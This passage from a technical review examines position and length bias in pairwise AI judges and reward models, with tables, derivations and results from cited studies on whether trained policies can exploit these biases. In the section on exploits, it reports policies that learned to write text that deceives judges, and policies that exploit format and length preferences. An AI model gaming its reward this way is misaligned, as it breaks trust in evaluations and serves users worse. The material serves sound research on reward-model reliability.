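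| Model | One fixed order | Reverse order | Random order | Average gap, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 75.8 | 29.6 | 51.0 | 22.1 |
| RM-R1-7B (DeepSeek version) | 54.7 | 52.8 | 51.0 | 6.2 |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen version) | 50.4 | 54.8 | 55.2 | 4.6 |
| Rubric-RM | 67.2 | 70.8 | 67.0 | 2.5 |
| Rubric-ARM | 71.0 | 71.8 | 70.8 | 1.3 |

In random order, RRM-7B was about as accurate as a coin flip. It would have looked like the best of the five on this benchmark if tested only in the favorable order. Order also changed its accuracy by 44 points on IFBench, another instruction-following benchmark, but by only 8 to 12 points on the remaining four.

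A small gap between the two fixed orders is good evidence of neutrality only if most of the benchmark's better responses are in one slot. RRM-7B's large swing implies that this is true of PPE-IFEval. If RRM-7B's slot preference was about the same on all pairs, at least 73 percent of the better responses must have been in one slot. With that imbalance, Rubric-ARM's change of 0.8 points between the orders means that its net preference for either slot was probably under 2 percentage points. Its judgments on individual pairs could still depend on order if the effects canceled out.

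Rubric-ARM, the paper's own method, writes a list of criteria for each prompt and then judges the two responses against them. The paper attributes Rubric-ARM's stability to shuffling the responses during the judge's training, but it includes no version trained without shuffling. Rubric-RM, an earlier system that also writes criteria, was nearly as stable, so the criteria may account for some of the stability.

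The source of RRM-7B's slot preference is unclear. The model, introduced in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), reasons about two responses before choosing one. Its prompt includes an instruction not to be influenced by response order. During reinforcement learning, it received a reward of +1 for choosing the response labeled as better and −1 otherwise. About one in seven of its training examples came from a set that GPT-4o had labeled, and most of the rest came from an existing preference dataset. The paper's main text doesn't describe shuffling the responses in training or running a swap test. GPT-4o's labels, an uneven split of the better responses between slots, or the language model from which training began could each have contributed to the slot preference.

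Starting models can have strong slot preferences. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) asked language models to choose between a correct and an incorrect mathematical proof. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which specializes in writing proofs, chose correctly 94.9 percent of the time when the correct proof came first and 9.8 percent when it came second. Training doesn't necessarily remove such a preference. In *ConsistRM* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning improved a reward model's consistency across orders by only 1.4 points. The problem also occurs with video. *AesRM* (2026) found that UniRM, a pairwise video reward model, picked the same slot in both orders on 30 percent of pairs in one benchmark and 10 percent in another.

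RRM-7B produced useful labels despite a strong slot preference on some tasks. *Reward Reasoning Model* used it to label pairs for DPO training of Qwen2.5-7B. The trained model's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 18.3 to 53.8. Labels from GPT-4o gave 51.9 and labels from the larger RRM-32B gave 55.4, with overlapping confidence intervals. The experiment didn't include order-corrected labels, so it can't show whether RRM-7B's slot preference lowered the trained model's score.

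### Answer position inside the text

Scalar reward models can also have a different kind of position bias, which depends on the order of text within their input. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five scalar reward models on questions that listed several possible answers, with each response naming one of them. Moving the correct answer to a different place in the list changed how often a reward model gave it the highest reward.

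Fein and colleagues found that all five models favored some answer positions over others, with deviations of 2 to 28 percent. The older DeBERTa model strongly favored the last option, while the four newer models favored the first option over the last. The effect was largest on grade-school math and much smaller on some other subjects.

Fein and colleagues' multiple-choice format labeled the options A to D, so a model might have been responding to the letter rather than the position. Their free-form format listed the options in a sentence without letters, and the effect remained. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the highest-scoring of the five models on a standard reward model benchmark, accuracy on math in this format differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct answer came first or last.

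This is consistent with the scalar reward model not being given a response's slot, because the list of options is part of the user's prompt, which is always in the model's input.

It also doesn't show that AI judges caused the bias. A judge that favors options listed first could have contributed by producing labels that favor responses choosing those options. A swap test wouldn't reveal this, because exchanging the two responses doesn't change the order of the options. But Fein and colleagues didn't trace the bias to any training labels. The labels can't be the whole explanation, because three of their models had the same training pipeline but different starting models, and their biases differed considerably. On math, the free-form gap between first and last place ranged from 4.4 points for the smallest of the three to 24.3 for Skywork-Llama-8B.

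Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the reward models. A reward model converts each text into a list of numbers, the activation $\mathbf{h}$, and its last layer turns that into a reward. They averaged the activations for responses whose chosen answer was in one place, did the same for responses whose answer was elsewhere, and subtracted. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that tracks answer position. They then removed the part of each activation that lies along it:

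$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

Suppose an activation has a component of 2 along $\mathbf{p}$ when the chosen answer is listed first and 0 when it is listed last. If the last layer gives that direction a weight of 0.5, being listed first adds 1 to the reward. Removing $\mathbf{p}$ from the activation makes the component 0 in both cases, which eliminates the bonus. For multiple-choice questions, Fein and colleagues removed a set of such directions covering the four answer positions.

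The table shows results on math questions before and after the removal, in percentage points. The multiple-choice column gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions, and the free-form column gives the accuracy gap between the first and last positions.

| Reward model | Multiple choice | Free-form |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27.7 → 4.3 | 37.2 → 8.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 → 16.0 | 4.4 → 2.4 |
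| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 → 6.4 | 7.5 → 2.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 → 7.9 | 18.2 → 16.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 → 7.7 | 24.3 → 19.1 |

The method worked very well for DeBERTa and less well for the newer models. On a few other datasets, it made the free-form gap slightly larger. This would be expected if some models represent answer position in several directions or mix it with other information, because removing a few directions would leave the rest of the position information in place. Average accuracy on the general benchmark RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 percent.

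Fein and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning could pass such biases on to policies, but they didn't train any policies to find out.

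## Whether a policy can learn to exploit position

A policy can raise its reward only by changing what it writes, and the text of a response doesn't normally determine the slot in which the judge sees it. In the standard pipeline, the policy therefore can't exploit a judge's preference for one slot. In some other training setups, one of these premises is false. No published experiment appears to have changed only how order is handled and then measured the resulting policy.

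### The argument, premise by premise

Suppose a policy answers the etiquette question, and a judge that favors the first slot compares this answer with another one. The answer would score higher in the first slot, but a script assigns the slots after the policy has finished writing. The argument that the policy can't exploit this has three premises:

- The policy affects its reward only through the text it writes.
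- The text doesn't affect which slot it gets.
- The slot adds the same amount to the reward whatever the text says.

In reinforcement learning, each sampled response pushes the policy's parameters in the direction that makes that response more probable, and the reward sets the strength of the push. If the slot adds a constant $c$ to every reward, its average contribution is

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,c\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x) = c\,\nabla\sum_y \pi(y\mid x) = c\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

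The pushes cancel because the probabilities of all possible responses always add up to 1.

In the standard pipeline, responses have no position during policy training, so position bias in the earlier preference labels can reach the policy only through text features that the reward model learned to reward, such as bulleted lists.

The third premise is the least certain. If some texts gain more than others from being read first, a policy whose responses always go first could learn to write such texts. It would then be exploiting a feature that helps only because the response is read first.

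### When the policy's response always has the same slot

When a pairwise judge supplies rewards during reinforcement learning, each response again has a position in the prompt. The judge compares each new response with a reference response, and a simple script might always put the new one first.

Many such setups use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as described in *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation. Training uses the resulting number, called the advantage, instead of the raw reward.

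If the reward is the judge's log-odds, a constant offset raises every response's reward and the group's average by the same amount, so it cancels exactly. If the reward is a probability, the offset doesn't cancel, because the logistic function flattens out near 0 and 1. Here are three invented responses that the judge compares with the same reference:

| Response | Lead over the reference on content | Log-odds, offset 2 | Probability, no offset | Probability, offset 2 | Probability, offset −2 |
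|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Middle | 1 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Best | 2 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Best minus weakest | 2 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.38 |

An offset of 2 in the policy's favor shrinks the gap between the best and weakest responses from 0.38 to 0.10. The ranking stays the same, so the policy still learns in the right direction. An offset of 2 against the policy leaves the gap at 0.38. These responses are all at least as good as the reference, so the offset moves them to an equally steep part of the curve.

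GRPO undoes most of the shrinkage when it divides by the standard deviation. The three responses' advantages are −1.30, 0.17 and 1.13 without the offset and −1.36, 0.33 and 1.02 with it. But this works only if the developer can read the judge's exact probabilities. If each reward is a single sampled win or loss, telling the best response from the weakest takes about five times as many comparisons with the offset as without it. A judge that always gives its more probable verdict would declare all three responses winners, and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

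Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) treat some saturation as useful in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, which presents a method from ByteDance. Their reward is the probability that a new response beats a fixed reference. It flattens once the policy clearly beats the reference on a prompt, which they argue discourages the policy from using irrelevant details to raise its reward further. An offset makes the reward flatten at the wrong point. With an offset of 2 in the policy's favor, the reward for a response that only equals the reference is less than half as sensitive to quality as it would be without the offset.

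They avoid this by judging both orders and averaging the two probabilities, so a response identical to the reference always gets 0.5.

### When slots vary between samples

If a script assigns slots at random for each comparison, the slot bonus no longer cancels within the group. Suppose the offset is 2, one response is as good as the reference, and another is better by 1. The weaker response gets 0.88 in the first slot and 0.12 in the second. The better one gets 0.95 in the first slot and 0.27 in the second. The weaker response gets the higher reward in one case out of four, when it is first and the better one is second.

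*GRRM* points out that such inversions push the policy in the wrong direction. They average out over many samples, since the better response earns 0.61 on average and the weaker one 0.50. The policy can't learn to influence chance, but the randomness adds variance and slows learning.

This reverses the usual advice about randomizing order. Random slots prevent stored labels from systematically favoring one source. But when responses are compared against a shared reference, putting them all in the same slot keeps their ranking correct, as long as they all gain equally from it, while randomizing the slot turns that gain into noise.

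Responses can also gain or lose by the luck of their position when they compete with each other. Suppose a script has the judge compare every pair of eight equally good responses once, always showing the earlier response first. With an offset of 1, the first response would win 73 percent of its comparisons on average and the last would win 27 percent.

Training the judge to be consistent reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. *J1* (2025) trained pairwise judges on both orders and rewarded consistency, but its best one still gave inconsistent verdicts on up to 20 percent of pairs.

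### When the policy chooses a position inside the text

A policy can't choose its slot, but it can choose where things appear in its own response. Fein and colleagues found that scalar reward models gave different rewards depending on where the chosen answer appeared in the user's list of options. The user writes that list, but the policy chooses which option to name.

The objective in the first section shows how strongly a policy could respond. The policy that maximizes it multiplies the original odds of a response by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the extra reward. Suppose the original policy names the first of four options 25 percent of the time, and the reward model adds 1 for doing so but scores all responses equally otherwise. The trained policy would then name the first option 48 percent of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 71 percent of the time with $\beta = 0.5$. This would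 make the policy less accurate on questions with a right answer.

If a user asks for three restaurants and a recommendation, the policy writes both the list and the recommendation, so it could move the restaurant it recommends to the favored position without changing its choice. This might be harmless, or even help a reader in a hurry, but it would be an exploit if the reward rose without the answer improving.

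Both cases are predictions, and neither exploit requires a judge that prefers one slot.

### When one model both answers and judges

A model acting as a judge outputs a choice between slots. If the same model is also the policy, it can express a slot preference directly, and training could strengthen that preference in its judging.

*Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (2024) trained one model as both policy and judge, and found that it could still judge after further training as a policy. Such a model might also keep any preference it had for responses in a particular position.

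In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, to argue about moral dilemmas and measured order effects in the model as both policy and judge. The model wrote eight arguments for each prompt, then judged all 28 pairs in both orders. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie in training. The policy and judge shared weights, so training changed both.

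The model became less sensitive to order when answering and more sensitive when judging:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answering: verdict on an ambiguous dilemma changes when the options are reversed | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Judging: preferred argument changes when the order is reversed | 29.9% | 38.5% |
| Judging: no consistent winner, including declared ties | 33.5% | 47.3% |

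The judging test used 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments. On pairs that the model judged consistently both before and after training, it agreed with people 82.4 percent of the time before training and 82.2 percent after.

This is the best evidence that training a policy can worsen order effects in a judge with the same weights, but it doesn't show that the model learned to exploit them. Training rewarded the arguments, not the verdicts, and verdicts that changed with the order counted as ties, so a preference for one slot gave no argument an advantage. The increase in order effects could be a side effect of learning to argue. Some of it could also be randomness, since the model ran at a temperature of 0.7 and the reported rates don't separate random changes from a preference for one slot. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained each version only once and had no run with a fixed judge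 for comparison.

### Writing-Zero's reward model and policy

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) tracked a pairwise reward model's preference for one position over the other during its training, then used the model to train a policy. They worked mainly on creative writing in Chinese. Both the reward model and the policy started from Qwen3-32B-Base, a language model that had not been trained as an assistant.

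The reward model reads two responses, writes criteria and a critique, and gives each response a score from 0 to 10. To build its fine-tuning data, the team took 1,000 pairs with known preferences and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge each pair in both orders. Claude gave the first response the higher score about 60 percent of the time. The team kept only the 500 pairs that Claude judged correctly in both orders, which gave 1,000 balanced examples.

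The fine-tuned model still favored the *second* response. It can't have learned this from the final verdicts in its examples, since those were evenly split between the slots. Kirin's evaluator also developed a slot preference without labels that favored a slot.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the reward model received +1 for scoring the preferred response higher and −1 for scoring it lower, with a smaller reward when it was correct by a narrow margin. A model trained this way can gain reward by favoring one position if the better response appears there more often. If the better response came second in 60 percent of pairs, always choosing the second would average a reward of 0.2. Jia and colleagues balanced the order, so always choosing the same position would average zero. During training, the share of verdicts for the first response moved toward 50 percent.

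That share still varied considerably from batch to batch, so they added a weight to correct verdicts:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{number of verdicts in the batch for the other slot}}{\text{half the batch size}}.$$

Suppose the model chooses the second response in 60 of 100 verdicts. A correct choice of the first response then gets a weight of 60/50 = 1.2, and a correct choice of the second gets 40/50 = 0.8, so training reinforces the less common choice more strongly. The weighting visibly reduced the variation between batches. Even if the model chooses each position equally often, order could still affect its verdicts on individual pairs.

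To train the policy, Jia and colleagues sampled a group of responses to each prompt and picked one at random as the reference. The reward model compared each of the others with the reference, and a response got +1 if it scored higher and −1 otherwise. The training algorithm used these values directly, without subtracting the group's average. The team dropped a prompt if the results were too one-sided, which for a group of 16 means at least 13 of the same sign.

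The description doesn't specify which slot held the reference. If it was always the same slot, any remaining slot preference would have made the results more one-sided. With 16 independent verdicts on evenly matched responses, the filter would drop about 2 percent of prompts if the judge had no offset and about 34 percent if it had an offset of 1. The policy would lose training data, but it still couldn't exploit the slot preference by writing differently.

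The resulting policy scored 3.84 on the team's writing test, up from 1.23 before training. A policy trained with a scalar reward model and GRPO scored 2.83, even though that reward model was more accurate on pairs of creative texts (64.7 against 57.5 percent). The comparison changed both the reward model and the training algorithm, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the lower slot preference. Jia and colleagues tested the batch weighting on the reward model but didn't train a second policy without the weighting.

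### The missing experiment

Other studies also took care with order but did not test its effect on a policy. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* compared each response with a reference in both orders, so the possible rewards were 0, ½ and 1. A policy trained with these rewards averaged 55.4 across several benchmarks, against 52.3 for a policy trained with rewards from another model, RM-R1. The paper credits randomized order with reducing position bias in policy training, but the comparison with RM-R1 changed the whole reward model, not just the handling of order.

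| Study | Order in the reward | What the policy comparisons changed |
|---|---|---|
| Xu, Zuo and colleagues | Both orders, averaged | Training method, reference response, value model |
| Jia and colleagues | Slot not specified | Reward model and algorithm together, number of votes |
| Rubric-ARM | Both orders, averaged | Reward model |
| De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues | Both orders, changed verdicts count as ties | Source of the dilemmas, whether training covered the reasoning |

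*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a paper on image preferences, warns that an order-dependent evaluator produces a spurious reward signal. It tests for this problem by swapping the images and measuring the evaluator's accuracy, not a policy's behavior. Bao and colleagues come closer to testing the effect on policies because they trained some without a vote, but removing the vote also removed repetition and filtering, so the comparison does not isolate position bias.

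A direct test would train several policies from the same starting model with the same order-biased judge. The judge would always see the policy's response first in one group, always second in another, in random order in a third, and in both orders with the rewards averaged in a fourth. People would then compare the policies. If the argument at the start of this section is right, the policies might learn at different speeds, but always being first wouldn't teach a policy to exploit that position.

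### Exploits that policies do learn

Policies readily exploit judges when they can do so through the text. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, to label data for training smaller judges. Some judges reasoned before giving a score and others scored immediately. Most experiments scored one response at a time, so position could not affect those scores.

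Policies trained with the non-reasoning judges reached nearly the maximum score from those judges, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell as training continued. Larger judges delayed this decline but didn't prevent it. Policies trained with the reasoning judges scored well with both those judges and gpt-oss-120b, but Liu and colleagues found that these policies did so by writing text that deceived the judges instead of answering well.

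A smaller experiment with pairwise judges showed the same pattern. Before policy training, the non-reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 90.0 percent of pairs and the reasoning judge on 94.8 percent. This modest difference was a poor predictor of how differently the policies would behave, and a judge's swap-test result may be just as poor a predictor.

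## Whether position bias leads policies to write longer responses

Policies often write longer responses after preference training, even when the extra length doesn't help the reader. The simplest explanation is that judges prefer longer responses and policies learn this from the judges' labels. There is good evidence that judges have length preferences and that policies exploit preferences of this kind. Position bias could also lead to longer responses, but only if the longer response in each pair tended to appear in the slot the judge favors. None of the studies below traces longer responses to position bias.

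### Length bias survives a slot swap

Length bias, which many papers call verbosity bias, is a preference for the longer (or shorter) of two equally good responses. The definition requires equal quality because longer responses are often better. If one answer about etiquette covers gifts and dining and a shorter one leaves them out, a judge that picks the longer answer may be right.

Averaging a judge's log-odds over both orders of a pair leaves length bias unchanged, as it does any content bias. Suppose a judge adds 1 to the log-odds of the response shown first, and 0.01 to those of the longer response for every extra token. If two equally good responses differ by 100 tokens, the log-odds for the longer one are 2 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second. The average is 1, which is the full length bonus, because the order offset cancels.

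In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to three creative-writing prompts in both orders, and counted a pair as a draw if the verdict changed. GPT-4 still tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in word count was large. Since the longer answers might have been better, they also compared GPT-4's choices with human ones on Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-4 usually agreed with people when they had chosen the longer answer, but much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. However, *Peering Through Preferences*, also from 2023, found no discernible difference in average length between the responses that AI or human annotators preferred and the ones they rejected.

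Soumik (2026), in a separate paper also called *Judging the Judges*, tried to hold quality fixed by having Gemini 2.5 Flash expand 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding new facts. The score below is the share of pairs in which a judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

| Judge | Length bias |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
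| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

On pairs of identical answers, none of these judges had a slot preference above 0.04, although allowing ties may have hidden some of it. Judging the padded pairs in both orders and counting disagreements as ties changed the length scores by at most 0.16 and didn't reliably reduce them.

Another way to find pairs of similar quality is to use those that human annotators rated as ties. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, the judge picked a winner in some of these pairs. It picked the longer response in 68.7 percent of those cases, and the share ranged from 53.6 percent in Yoruba to 79.4 percent in Spanish.

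Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no correlation between response length and verdict on MT-Bench. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which clearly favored padded responses in Soumik's test. The MT-Bench pairs weren't matched for quality and the study used a single judging prompt, so Soumik's padded pairs are a more direct test of length bias.

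Norman and colleagues' results also don't suggest that judges with stronger position bias have stronger length bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the strongest slot preferences and two of the lower length correlations. But with 2,391 pairs, chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.02, so these judges can't be ranked by length bias.

Position bias and length bias occurred together in some AI judges in 2023. Saito and colleagues cite a test in which lengthening an answer by repeating items in a list fooled GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 more than 90 percent of the time and GPT-4 less than 10 percent. GPT-4 was also the most consistent of the three when the order of the answers was swapped. However, a weak judge can have both biases without either causing the other.

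### How a slot preference could become a length preference

A reward model can learn to reward length from a judge that has no length bias. Suppose one source writes 100 tokens more than another, their responses are equally good, and the longer response always goes first. A judge with an offset of 1 picks it 73 percent of the time. If the reward model reads only length and adds $w$ for each token, it predicts that the longer response wins with probability $\sigma(100w)$. Matching the labels requires

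$$\sigma(100w) = \sigma(1), \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = 0.01.$$

The result depends entirely on how the developer orders the responses:

| Order | Average label for the longer response | Reward per extra token |
|---|---|---|
| Longer source always first | 0.73 | +0.01 |
| Longer source first on 75% of pairs | 0.62 | +0.005 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0 |
| Shorter source always first | 0.27 | −0.01 |

The signs reverse for a judge that favors the second slot. Position bias could therefore just as easily make responses shorter as longer.

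Even a small reward per token can matter. If response lengths follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, reweighting responses by $e^{r/\beta}$, as the usual objective does, raises the average length by

$$\frac{w s^2}{\beta}.$$

With $w = 0.01$ and $s = 50$ tokens, the average response grows by 25 tokens at $\beta = 1$ and by 250 at $\beta = 0.1$. A real reward model takes the whole text as input, so it would probably spread the bonus over everything that distinguishes the two sources, such as formatting and vocabulary. The effect on length would then be smaller.

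We can tell this effect apart from a judge's own length bias by comparing win rates at different length gaps. If the slot is responsible, the longer source wins 73 percent of evenly matched pairs whether its response is 10 tokens longer or 300. A judge with length bias should favor the longer response more strongly as the gap grows. Saito and colleagues, who had swapped the slots, found the second pattern for GPT-4 overall.

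Two samples from one model under the same settings are already in random order, so a response's position is unlikely to correlate with its length. Such samples also tend to be similar in length. In *JudgeBench* (2024), which pairs a correct and an incorrect response from one model, the two averaged 562 and 561 tokens.

In other datasets, a link between slot and length can arise by accident. In Soumik's padded pairs, the longer answer was in the first slot 34 times out of 50. A judge that always chose the first slot would therefore pick the longer answer 34 times and the shorter one 16 times, giving it a length bias score of +0.36. Soumik also confused slot with length when scoring the verdicts in the original analysis. The revised paper corrects the scores, but one sentence still describes all five judges as preferring concise answers.

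Averaging over both orders prevents these effects unless longer responses gain more from going first. In that case, half of the extra gain remains as a length bonus. For example, if each extra 100 tokens added 0.2 to a response's gain from the first slot, the reward model would learn a bonus of 0.001 per token after averaging. Shi and colleagues found only a weak link between response length and the direction of position bias, so there is little reason to expect a large bonus of this kind.

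### Length in the RLAIF study

Lee and colleagues found that their fine-tuned baseline wrote summaries averaging 132 characters, compared with 164 for the policy trained on AI labels and 161 for the policy trained on human labels.

Human evaluators may have preferred the trained policies' summaries partly for their length. To estimate the effect of length, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted an evaluator's choice from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths. They then used the regression to predict the win rate for summaries of equal length.

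| Comparison with the baseline | Win rate | After length correction |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, AI labels from PaLM 2 L | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries, human labels | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries, AI labels from PaLM 2 XS | 68% | 59% |
| Summaries, direct scoring by PaLM 2 XS | 74% | 65% |
| Helpfulness, AI labels | 63% | 61% |
| Helpfulness, human labels | 64% | 61% |

For summaries, correcting for length removes more than half of each label-trained policy's margin above a 50 percent win rate in the top two rows. The effect on helpfulness is much smaller. Lee and colleagues also tried the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, but neither human nor AI labels produced a meaningful improvement after they corrected for length.

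Position bias is a poor explanation for the longer summaries. The AI labels were averaged over both orders, which removes most of the effect of a constant bias toward one position. Training on human labels, which involved no AI judge, lengthened the summaries by almost the same amount. People can also favor one position, but that would have lengthened the summaries only if the longer summary in each pair had tended to appear there.

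Results for the other two summary policies also suggest that position bias doesn't lead to longer responses. PaLM 2 XS was about three times as likely as PaLM 2 L to choose by slot, yet its policy lost 9 points after the length correction, compared with 12 for the policy trained with PaLM 2 L. The policy trained with direct scoring, which has no slots, also lost 9 points. This evidence is indirect because Lee and colleagues don't report average lengths for these two policies.

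The corrected win rates are rough estimates. Lee and colleagues note that their method works only if the regression has captured the relationship between length and preference. A longer summary may also be better because it includes more of the original post, so the correction could remove some of the real improvement in quality. The figures therefore don't show how much of the extra length was an exploit.

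*AlpacaFarm* (2023), an earlier experiment that simulated human feedback with language models, also found that responses lengthened after training on either human or simulated preferences. The average response grew from 278 characters to 570 when a reward model picked the best of 16 samples. With PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, the average was 637, though the paper gives this figure in tokens, perhaps by mistake.

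### How policies pick up length and format preferences

A small number of one-sided labels can be enough to change a policy's style. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Lists to Emojis*, using lists and bold text instead of length. They removed every example of the format from preference data, then added pairs of responses that were identical except for the format, with the formatted version always labeled as better.

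| List pairs added | How often the reward model preferred the list |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% |

The smallest addition was no more than about 100 pairs. For their main policy experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a reward model trained with 0.7 percent bold pairs and 1.4 percent list pairs. Policies trained with PPO or with repeated rounds of DPO used these formats more than a policy trained once with DPO on a fixed set of responses. One round of the repeated DPO, on 20,000 prompts, produced about as much format bias as the single DPO run on 60,000. Methods that keep sampling from the current policy have more chances to find responses that the reward model scores highly.

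If a developer always put each source's responses in the same slot, even in a small part of a dataset, the reward model might learn a similar preference. But Zhang and colleagues' added pairs were unusually effective because the two responses differed only in format, and the same format always won. A source that writes longer responses would win less reliably from the favored slot, and its responses would differ from the others in many ways besides length.

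Policies can also produce much longer responses when no judge has compared responses in two positions. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trained policies with a discriminator, a model that learns to tell a policy's responses from expert ones. With the discriminator frozen, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. When the discriminator kept learning from the policy's new responses, the average grew only from 553 to 648 tokens, and the resulting policy won 84.2 percent of direct comparisons with the one trained using the frozen discriminator. Both discriminators could use length as a feature, but the frozen one couldn't adjust when the policy's responses became much longer than the expert ones.

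More recent reward models don't all favor length. Fein and colleagues tested five of them on grade-school math questions, each with an incorrect answer, a concise correct answer and a verbose correct answer. These averaged 184, 171 and 477 words, respectively. A reward model without length bias should score the concise and verbose correct answers above the incorrect one equally often.

The older DeBERTa model usually chose the correct answer when it was verbose but did no better than chance when it was concise. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was verbose than when it was concise, and sometimes gave a short wrong answer more reward than a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to reduce length bias, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. A policy trained with such a reward model might learn to write too little.

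Skywork-Llama-8B, one of these newer models, shows why the definition of length bias requires equal quality. Its rewards had a correlation of 0.27 with response length on the general benchmark RewardBench 2. This doesn't establish a preference for length itself, because the benchmark doesn't hold quality fixed and longer responses there may often be better.

### Whether discarding order-decided pairs favors longer responses

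Some developers discard pairs if swapping the order of the two responses changes the judge's verdict. If the judge also has length bias, this filter can strengthen the association between length and winning.

Suppose a judge always gives its more probable verdict, has an offset of 1, and adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the longer response. The true quality difference between the longer and shorter responses follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so each is better half the time. The judge picks the longer response in both orders when it is better by more than 0.5, but picks the shorter one in both orders only when that one is better by more than 1.5. Otherwise, the verdict depends on the order.

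| Judge and filter | Pairs kept | Longer response wins |
|---|---|---|
| No offset, all pairs kept | 100% | 69% |
| Offset 1, random order, all pairs kept | 100% | 62% |
| Offset 1, order-decided pairs discarded | 38% | 82% |

The filter makes the longer response win more often than it would with no position bias. Every label it keeps is correct, but it keeps a pair when the longer response is better by 1 and discards it when the shorter response is better by 1. Length and quality would therefore be positively correlated in the pairs used to train a reward model.

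Several findings make this plausible. Pairs decided by response order are mostly close ones, and *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that verdicts often changed on questions where the judge's separate scores for the two responses were almost equal. A large difference in length can make the judge clearly prefer one response in such a pair, as it did for GPT-4 in Saito and colleagues' test. A filter that removes pairs with inconsistent verdicts would then keep the pair.

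*Who Judges Matters* (2026) measured the same kind of effect for a different bias, judges' preferences for responses from particular model families. Verdicts changed with the order of the responses on 55.4 percent of pairs, and the main analysis counted those pairs as zero preference. Restricting the analysis to consistent pairs roughly tripled the measured preference, to 0.211. Dropping that many zeros from a simple average would multiply it by about 2.2. According to the paper, the restriction also changes the mix of judges, because some give many more consistent verdicts than others.

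The closest example from training is Bao and colleagues' filter, which keeps pairs based on a vote across both orders. With the 70B judge, the winning responses in the kept pairs were much longer than the losing ones. This fits the prediction, but it doesn't show that the filter caused the difference, since the length gap may have been just as large before filtering. To test this, Bao and colleagues would need to compare lengths in the kept and discarded pairs, using human ratings to account for quality.

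## What each correction for order removes and what it costs

A developer can correct for position bias by discarding pairs whose verdict depends on the order, randomizing the order, combining judgments from both orders, subtracting an estimate of the judge's offset, or changing the judge. These corrections differ in how many judge calls they need and how much of the order effect they remove. Most of them leave content bias unchanged.

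In the invented etiquette example, the judge gave the bowing answer a probability of 0.60 in the first slot and 0.30 in the second, and its order offset was 0.63. The corrections turn those readings into different labels:

| Correction | Judge calls per pair | Label for the bowing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1 | 0.60 or 0.30, by chance |
| Subtract the offset | 1 | 0.44 |
| Average the log-odds | 2 | 0.44 |
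| Average the probabilities | 2 | 0.45 |
| Call disagreements ties | 2 | 0.50 |
| Discard disagreements | 2 | None |

### Random order and averaged probabilities

Randomizing the order of the two responses requires no extra judge calls, but it adds noise and shrinks the margin between them. Judging both orders and averaging the probabilities removes that noise, but the margin stays smaller.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, a method for ranking models with several judges, related the compression to how strongly a judge favors one slot. Let $D$ be the chance that the judge picks the first of two equally good responses, minus the chance that it picks the second. For an offset $b$, $D=\tanh(b/2)$. For close pairs, averaging multiplies the log-odds of the label by about

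$$1-D^2.$$

A judge that picks the first of two equally good responses 90 percent of the time has $D = 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, so 36 percent of the margin remains. In the etiquette example, the offset is small and 91 percent of the margin remains, so the two kinds of averaging give almost the same result.

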